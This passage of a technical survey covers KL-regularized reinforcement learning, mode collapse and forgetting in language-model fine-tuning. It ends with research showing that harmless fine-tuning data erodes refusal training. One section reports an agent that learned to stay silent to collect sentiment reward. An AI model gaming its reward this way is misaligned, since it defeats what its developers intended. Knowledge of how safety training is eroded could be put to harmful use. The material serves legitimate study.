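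Chat models are also different because developers usually keep the pretrained output layer when fine-tuning them. Without a randomly initialized output layer, the large initial errors that cause the distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theorem need not arise.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, also question the remedy of probing before full fine-tuning. They study a task that needs all the pretrained features plus one new one. Probing first doesn't lead to zero test error on this task, because the head adjusts the weights of the old features to make up for the missing one. Full fine-tuning then starts with the wrong weights, so the old features move. Boursier and Flammarion instead let the output layer learn much faster than the hidden layer throughout training. In the limit, if the unit that will learn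 the new feature starts with very small weights, it changes direction while the pretrained units stay fixed. The number of examples this takes grows with the size of the input but not with the number of pretrained features.

Their proof assumes that the features are at right angles and that only one is missing. In an earlier test on the animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that using a higher learning rate for the head worked less well than probing first.

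## What a KL penalty preserves from the reference model

Developers who fine-tune a language model on rewards can keep it close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the reference model, rather than relying on the optimizer. The penalized objective has exactly one optimum, in which responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. But a behavior that the reward ignores can still become more or less common.

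### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, r(y) the reward for that response, and q the policy in training. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q, p),

where the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divide by the total:

p_β(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

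Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p_β(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. When we substitute that into the objective, the terms containing log p cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, p_β).

Z doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective's only maximum is therefore at q = p_β.

For any two responses y and y′, the closed form gives

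p_β(y)/p_β(y′) = p(y)/p(y′) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model for any β. In the running example, the second good response stays three times as likely as the first. With β = 1, the three probabilities go from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36.

### The filtered model

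Developers often use a binary reward, which is 1 for a response that an automatic checker accepts and 0 for any other. As β falls toward 0, p_β then puts less and less probability on wrong responses. Its limit is the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on giving a correct response. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The closed form gives these probabilities:

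| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 (wrong) | Answer 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model is correct half the time, so the limit doubles the probability of each correct answer.

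β has to approach zero without reaching it. At β = 0, every policy that is always correct gets the same score. At any positive β, however small, the divergence breaks the tie. If A is the reference model's total probability of a correct answer, any policy q that is always correct satisfies

KL(q, p) = KL(q, filtered model) + log(1/A).

The filtered model is therefore the always-correct policy closest to the reference model. In the running example, its divergence is log(1/0.4), about 0.92, compared with 1.20 for always giving the second good response and 2.30 for always giving the first.

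The effect of a given β depends on how often the reference model is correct. For the optimum to be correct 90 percent of the time, β must be about 0.228 if the reference model is correct 10 percent of the time, and about 0.455 if the reference model is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore considers the target share of correct answers a more meaningful setting than β.

### Comparison with linear programming methods

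Average reward is a linear function of the probabilities, so the methods from earlier sections could also choose among the best policies. In Dymetman's example, the optimal face is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that gives the same correct answer every time.

| Method | Policy it selects |
|---|---|
| Simplex method | All probability on one correct answer |
| Logarithmic barrier | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0, 0) |
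| Halpern PDHG from the reference model, no restart | (0.267, 0.387, 0.347, 0, 0) |
| KL penalty, β → 0 | (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) |

A KL penalty preserves the ratios between the reference model's probabilities for the correct answers. The Halpern method preserves the differences between these probabilities instead, and the barrier method converges to the analytic center, which does not depend on them.

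Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, prove a more general result for linear programs whose variables are probabilities, including programs with further linear constraints. As the penalty weakens, the penalized solution approaches the optimal solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point. Its error shrinks exponentially in 1/β, much faster than the error along the logarithmic barrier's central path, which shrinks in proportion to μ. In Dymetman's example, the two wrong answers together have a probability of 14.8 percent under the barrier at μ = 0.1 and about 0.005 percent under the KL penalty at β = 0.1.

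Reversing the arguments of the divergence preserves the same ratios. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum for a penalty of β KL(p, q) as

β p(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant, this penalty is a logarithmic barrier that weights the logarithm of each response's probability by its reference probability. As β goes to 0, the optimum therefore approaches a weighted center of the optimal face, and with these weights that center is again the filtered model.

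### Traits that shift although the reward ignores them

The KL penalty preserves the reference model's proportions only among responses with equal rewards, and most traits occur across responses with different rewards. Suppose that the reward measures only correctness and that 40 percent of the reference model's answers are correct. Suppose also that 60 percent of the correct answers are formal in tone, but only 30 percent of the wrong ones are.

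| Type of answer | Reference model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and formal | 24% | 60% |
| Correct and informal | 16% | 40% |
| Wrong and formal | 18% | 0% |
| Wrong and informal | 42% | 0% |
| All formal answers | 42% | 60% |

Formality rises from 42 to 60 percent because the reference model's formal answers were correct more often than its informal ones (57 percent compared with 28 percent). A weaker penalty on wrong answers produces a smaller increase. When β is set so that 90 percent of answers are correct, 57 percent of all answers are formal.

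As 1/β rises, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward under the current policy. A yes-or-no trait keeps its frequency at every β only if it is independent of the reward under the reference model. The penalty preserves the reference model's mix of answers at each reward level, so in this example 60 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones are formal at every β.

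An always-correct policy could keep formality at 42 percent by making the informal correct answers more likely. Its divergence from the reference model would be at least 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the filtered model. The penalty therefore favors the filtered model, even though its formality has changed and the other policy is just as correct.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately, and developers compute the penalty on the prompts they train on. The objective contains neither a reward nor a penalty for any other prompt. Changes in the model's responses to those other prompts depend on the parameters it uses for all prompts, as in supervised fine-tuning.

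### Near-ties and inherited biases

Two rewards count as equal only if their difference is small compared with β. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on a learned model of people's preferences, usually turns this split into a reward difference of log(51/49), or about 0.04. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, a model trained with β = 1 gives them in a ratio of 51 to 49. With β = 0.01, the ratio is about 98 to 2.

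Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, in which minority preferences almost disappear. They also object that the penalty preserves the reference model's biases, even when the reward model is perfect. If people like coffee and tea equally but the reference model suggests coffee 80 percent of the time, the optimum does too.

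Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety in the policy's responses, so that the response probabilities match people's preferences. In practice, they restricted this term to responses that resemble natural language. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 with their method and 2.23 with the KL penalty.

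Whether training treats correct responses equally also depends on the rest of the objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has a correct answer in its prompt. The copy assigns higher probability to responses that resemble this answer, so two correct responses can receive different feedback. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, reinforcement learning with any positive KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation kept only the group that the reference model slightly favored, however strong the penalty was.

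### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The closed form has the same structure as Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, and p_β is the posterior. With a binary reward, as β approaches 0, the posterior approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct.

This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A developer can sample exactly from the filtered model without training, by drawing answers from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones. In Dymetman's example, this takes two draws per correct answer on average.

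Alignment researchers disagree about how much the Bayesian reading justifies the penalty. Supporters of this reading argue that maximizing reward alone treats a language model as a decision-maker that needs only one best response. They see the model as a distribution over text and think its variety is worth keeping even if the reward is accurate.

Critics reply that the best action is usually not random. If people want ten different suggestions, they say, the reward should measure variety instead of relying on closeness to web text as a shortcut. They value the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for developers to keep the reward model accurate. Supporters answer that feedback on complex tasks may never become reliable, and that staying close to existing text would then limit how far a policy can exploit errors in that feedback.

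Much of this dispute depends on whether a reward can cover everything people care about. If it can, the proportions of two tied responses don't matter. If it can't, the reference model's proportions may contain useful information that the reward lacks, though they may also contain biases like the one toward coffee.

### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

The derivation allows q to be any distribution, but a network of a given design can represent only some of them. If the filtered model is not among these, a small β can favor a policy that looks nothing like it. For two policies q and q′, the difference in the objective is

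J(q′) − J(q) = (share correct under q′ − share correct under q) − β [KL(q′, p) − KL(q, p)].

When β is small enough, even a small advantage in correctness outweighs any difference in divergence. Dymetman compares two policies in the five-answer example. One is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps the reference model's ratios among the correct answers. The other is correct 98 percent of the time but gives answer 3 in 88 percent of cases. For β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

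Dymetman argues that language models will often face this choice. They generate text one token at a time, so they can easily learn to repeat a single correct answer by making each of its tokens very likely. But to match the filtered model, they must coordinate the probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge.

A small experiment illustrates the argument. The possible responses are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model, which is correct about 35 percent of the time, can use both earlier tokens to choose the third. The trained policy can use only the second, so it cannot represent the filtered model. After training, its most likely sequences were:

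| β | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000: 37% |
| 0.2 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 000: 97% |
| 0.05 | 000: 99.3% |

The filtered model gives about 49 percent of its probability to the other six correct sequences, while the trained policy gives them almost none. The pattern was similar with eight different reference models.

Dymetman points out that a policy with the same restriction could come much closer to the filtered model. But the closest one, measured by KL divergence from the filtered model, was correct only about 39 percent of the time, so the restriction forces a tradeoff between correctness and closeness to the filtered model. A restricted policy that is always correct can produce at most three sequences, because the second token must determine both of the others.

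The further collapse from three sequences to one happened instead because training missed a policy that scores higher. A policy that gives 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions is always correct and diverges less from the reference model than one that always gives 000, so it scores higher at every positive β. Dymetman saw a similar failure with an unrestricted policy, which could represent the filtered model but still collapsed when training began with a small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

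*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as merely opposing collapse and needing careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, which makes the outcome probabilities proportional to the rewards. The penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and only keeps the policy close to the reference model.

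### Small divergences in unfamiliar situations

A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model can still behave very differently from it. Conditioning the reference model on an event of probability A produces a policy with a KL divergence of log(1/A) from it, so a policy with a divergence of 10 nats can always do something that the reference model does only once in about 22,000 responses.

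Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine the KL penalty when the reference model imitates people whose conduct developers trust. A policy can be close to the reference model without being close to those people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1 percent because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the reference model has a divergence of 0 from it, and the people's divergence from it is only 0.01, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

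Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then pursues the reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first. The two have made the same predictions so far, so past data can't distinguish them.

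Once the event occurs, a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward therefore has a divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. This limit applies to the total over the policy's entire future, not to each action. More training data helps only by increasing the complexity of the simplest events that have never happened, and that complexity grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behavior in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The reference model was Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's part. They limited the total divergence over a 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 instead of using a penalty.

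With a KL limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and shorter turns left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the reference model gave further silence a high probability. With a limit of 10, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the reference model's conversations better than the agent's 85 percent of the time at a limit of 10 and 89 percent at a limit of 20.

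Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the agent stayed within a divergence of 10 from the reference model but moved further than that from the people whose writing the model imitates. They also found that silent turns were at least as common in longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, although the average divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence, not the average per token.

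The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behavior that the reference model doesn't rule out, but it doesn't establish the theory's other claim, that the policies with the highest rewards are generally simple. The idealized imitator is impossible to build, though Cohen and colleagues expect the problem to matter more as real models reason more carefully about possibilities they can't exclude.

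Many current training recipes drop the penalty. Dymetman cites researchers who consider it needlessly restrictive for models that write long chains of reasoning. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that policies trained without it usually stay fairly close to the reference model, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence.

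## Which equally rewarded policy reinforcement learning reaches

Without a KL penalty, all policies that always answer correctly earn the same reward, so the training method alone determines which one training reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning reaches the filtered model, the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that the most likely correct answer crowds out the others. Each result holds for the kind of update it assumes, but real training matches neither assumption exactly.

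### Filtering and refitting

On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model. In its simplest form, the developer samples responses, discards the wrong ones and fits the model to the rest. Discarding the wrong responses is called rejection sampling, and it produces the filtered version of the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove in a lemma that, as with the KL penalty, this is the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy in KL divergence.

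Their theorem describes training as a repetition of two steps:

q_t = the always-correct q with the smallest KL(q, π_t),

π_(t+1) = the policy π the model can represent with the smallest KL(q_t, π).

The first step filters the current policy π_t, and the second refits the model to the result. The link to reinforcement learning is the policy gradient, the gradient of the average reward. For a reward of 0 or 1 it equals

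Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = V Σ q(y) ∇log π(y),

where V is the policy's success rate and q its filtered version. A policy gradient step therefore points in the same direction as a supervised step on the filtered responses. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the repeated steps converge to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy.

One assumption is that the possible policies form an exponential family, in which the logits depend linearly on the parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy this. Another assumption is that the family contains an always-correct policy. A softmax policy gives every response nonzero probability, so it can be always correct only in the limit. Finally, each refit must be exact, or the errors across all refits must have a finite sum.

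Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and only the first two are correct. Filtering out the incorrect answer changes the distribution to (2/3, 1/3, 0). If the model can represent any distribution, fitting it exactly to this one completes the training in one step, and the first answer is still twice as likely as the second.

### Small steps favor the likelier answer

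Policy gradient methods usually take a small step and then sample again, instead of refitting the model completely. To see the effect, give each answer its own logit zᵢ, so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ). The derivative of log p_k with respect to zᵢ is 1 − pᵢ if k = i and −pᵢ otherwise. Summing over the answers, the average reward r̄ changes with zᵢ at the rate

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The bracket is the advantage of answer i, its reward compared with the average. The factor pᵢ appears because the model produces answer i with that frequency. Gradient ascent with very small steps changes each logit at this rate, and the log of a ratio of probabilities is a difference of logits, so

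d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄).

If both answers are correct, the right-hand side is (1 − r̄)(pᵢ − pⱼ), which is positive whenever answer i is more likely than answer j. The more likely answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, although their rewards are equal. Two equally likely answers stay equally likely, but even a small difference between them grows.

Natural policy gradient avoids this by measuring each step by how much it changes the distribution, not the logits. It is a form of mirror descent with the entropy potential. The factor pᵢ cancels, each logit changes at the rate rᵢ − r̄, and the log-ratio changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, which is zero for a tie. Starting from (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the two methods give the correct answers these probabilities:

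| Success rate | Natural policy gradient | Plain gradient ascent | Ratio under plain ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.200, 0.100 | 0.200, 0.100 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.333, 0.167 | 0.355, 0.145 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.600, 0.300 | 0.751, 0.149 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.660, 0.330 | 0.925, 0.065 | 14.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.666, 0.333 | 0.976, 0.023 | 42.8 |

Natural policy gradient ends at (2/3, 1/3, 0), while plain gradient ascent approaches (1, 0, 0). If R is the ratio between the correct answers under plain ascent, it is related to the success rate V by

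V/(1 − V) = (4/7)(R − 1)³(R + 1)/R².

The ratio R therefore has no upper limit and eventually grows like the square root of the odds of success. Its growth slows as the reward saturates, because the advantage of a correct answer, 1 − V, shrinks toward zero. Plain ascent takes about 10 units of training time to reach a success rate of 90 percent, 62 to reach 99 percent and 530 to reach 99.9 percent. The paper on mode collapse describes the ratio as growing exponentially, but it grows more slowly than that for tied answers. If training stops at 90 percent, the ratio is 5 to 1, and the second answer is still more common than at the start.

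Müller and colleagues show that natural gradient ascent with very small steps is equivalent to gradually weakening a KL penalty. The policy at time t is the exact optimum for a penalty of strength β = 1/t, so stopping at time 5 has the same effect as a penalty of strength 0.2.

### Why the two results differ

A plain gradient step moves the policy only part of the way toward the target that an exact refit would reach. In the example, a step of size 1 raises the logits of the correct answers by 0.14 and 0.07 and lowers that of the wrong answer by 0.21. The ratio of the correct answers' probabilities rises from 2 to about 2.15. Continued training toward the original target, (2/3, 1/3, 0), would eventually bring the ratio back to 2. But the next samples come from the new policy, so the new target has a ratio of about 2.15 and the ratio does not return to 2.

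Plain gradient ascent violates the theorem's condition that the refit errors have a finite sum. The error of each refit is at least log(1/V), which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. Under plain gradient ascent, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. Under natural policy gradient, the failure rate shrinks exponentially, so the errors have a finite sum and the theorem applies. Natural policy gradient is also a counterexample to the mode-collapse paper's claim that collapse is inevitable under any optimization algorithm.

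Earlier convergence proofs did not determine how probability is divided among equally optimal actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) tracks only the total probability of the optimal actions when there are several. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) proves its convergence rate only for a unique optimal policy, because training might otherwise commit to one optimal action over another. Initial probabilities can matter even when rewards differ. In an example from the 2020 paper, the best action started with probability 0.01 and a worse one with 0.05, and plain gradient ascent needed more than 7,000 steps to escape from the worse one.

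Language models share parameters between responses, so their updates follow neither formula exactly. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and typically divides by the standard deviation. In the three-answer example, with large groups, the division multiplies all the logit changes by the same factor, so it speeds up the late stages but leaves the ratio at each success rate unchanged.

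An answer can also gain a lead by having more ways to reach it. In a grid experiment from the mode-collapse paper, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another with the same reward. GRPO found both goals early but ended up choosing the first nearly 100 percent of the time, despite an added reward for randomness. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google language model, on problems with many valid answers. With a KL penalty, samples from the GRPO model covered 16 percent of the valid answers in a causal reasoning task, compared with 44 percent when the researchers divided each reward by the frequency of its answer. In the three-answer example, that correction would lead to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and erase the original 2-to-1 ratio.

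### Forgetting under supervised and on-policy training

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from an OpenAI model for chemistry.

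The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, a measure of similarity to the original model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

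To study ties directly, they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so an image of a 4 had five correct answers. They pretrained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it only on digits, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In another, the label was randomly either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones.

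Across all these runs, the KL divergence on the digit task predicted forgetting on the clothing task better than any other measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(initial policy, trained policy) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained policy, initial policy) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
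| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, the best predictor was KL(initial policy, trained policy), with an R² of 0.71. The theorem concerns the opposite direction, KL(trained policy, initial policy). The weak results for weight changes fit the earlier finding that models with similar parameters can behave differently.

The researchers then tested the explanation with supervised "oracle" labels, drawn for each image from the always-correct distribution closest to the pretrained network's predictions. Fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the target distribution matters more than the type of algorithm. It also suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the closest policy, because if it had, the oracle labels would have had little advantage. Plain gradient ascent would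 miss the closest policy, but incomplete training could also explain the result.

A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions showed that the benefit came from using the model's own samples rather than from penalizing mistakes. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took them from another model, behaved more like supervised fine-tuning.

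### Whether KL divergence explains the difference

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but explains it differently. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target, policy), which penalizes a policy for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(policy, target), which allows the policy to concentrate on one part, so one might expect it to forget more.

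Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. One part of the target distribution represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more: it lost 70 percent of its overlap with the old part, and supervised training lost 64 percent. When the policy had two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved the one for the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while supervised training lost 12 percent of that overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the second case closer to a real language model. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far enough from the policy's starting point.

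In their language model experiments, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the training task and "drop" the average fall on other tasks, both in percentage points:

| Model and training task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
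| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

In another experiment, they sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. The result is harder to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because the training caused severe forgetting even though the answers came from the filtered model, as the oracle labels did. The model may have learned those few answers rather than the distribution behind them. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. Across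 two smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned general knowledge, training on its own answers produced a smaller divergence than training on another model's (3.0 compared with 9.2), but slightly more forgetting (14.0 points compared with 11.9).

Training a model on its own responses doesn't guarantee that it will retain earlier skills. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or on-policy self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model grades every token. Self-distillation reached 56 percent on mathematics after the first stage, compared with 45 percent for GRPO, but fell to 34 percent by the end. Its final score on tool use was 10 percent, down from 49 percent for the original model. GRPO finished above the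 original model in every category. Both methods used the model's own responses, so the training objective must also affect retention.

### Strategy collapse

Tied responses can differ in method as well as wording: one might solve a problem by algebra and another by geometry. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups responses into strategies using the kernel between their log-probabilities. Two responses belong to the same strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and training on other responses affects both similarly. When another language model sorted correct solutions to mathematics problems by method, the kernel was much larger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods.

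Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GRPO and its variants DAPO and GSPO train a policy to put nearly all its probability for a prompt on one strategy. The theorem assumes a very small learning rate and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 100 percent. The result extends the rich-get-richer effect from single answers to groups of answers that training reinforces together.

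Concentration on one correct method wouldn't lower the reward on that prompt, but Huang and colleagues' second theorem links it to lower accuracy across many questions. Under the theorem, accuracy on a test with varied answers requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and continued concentration eventually leaves too few. In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then suddenly collapsed under all three algorithms and under GRPO with a KL penalty. Four-option science questions were an exception, and the theorem doesn't cover them because so many of them share the same answer.

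The KL penalty preserves the proportions of tied responses. Huang and colleagues' result that the penalty fails is consistent with this rule, because it concerns strategies whose effective rewards differ by much more than β.

Their remedy gives the model four suggested methods for each training problem and penalizes uneven growth among them. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3 percent when trained with GRPO. Adding only the suggestions to GRPO did not improve this score, so the gain depended on keeping the methods balanced during training.

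### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A correctness reward also doesn't depend on the language a model reasons in. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with rewards only for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but the model also began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on several languages, mainly these two.

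The training included a weak KL penalty, with β = 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps over the 10,400 steps of training. If each of these 26 intervals had reached its penalized optimum, the overall effect would have been the same as one penalty with β = 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. The penalty limited how quickly the policy changed but did little to keep it near the pretrained model.

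Ties may not be the only cause of the mixing. If mixed-language reasoning was correct more often, even the filtered model would contain more of it, as with formality in the earlier example. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. That drop is weak evidence that language and correctness were linked, since adding a second goal can lower performance on the first for other reasons. Reasoning also grew longer during training, although no reward mentioned length. DeepSeek connects this growth with more checking and trying alternative solutions, so length was probably a linked variable that rose because longer reasoning produced more correct answers.

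## How harmless fine-tuning data weakens safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Most fine-tuning datasets contain no such requests, so the training loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them. Experiments since 2023 have found that models fine-tuned on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, often refuse less than before, although the decline ranges from almost none to nearly total.

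### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of instructions about images. Each model then received 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the percentage of responses that scored 5:

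| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

For each dataset, the researchers used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt doesn't explain the increase. Safety fell unevenly, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently more vulnerable than other categories.

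### Newer models

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) later found the same effect in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In every case, the models fulfilled more of 440 unsafe requests after fine-tuning than before. The share of fulfilled requests also varied with the seed, in the most extreme case from 73 to 82 percent.

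*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that larger models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, also became substantially more harmful after one epoch of training on Dolly. More specialized data can weaken refusal too. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on grade-school mathematics did so in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

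A model might also comply more because fine-tuning has damaged its general abilities. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) checked for this in models that take spoken input. In Kimi-Audio, compliance with harmful requests rose by 53 percentage points, while accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest effects. Fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely from 6 to 75 percent. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples brought that share down to 0, but the same fine-tuning then raised it to 60 percent.

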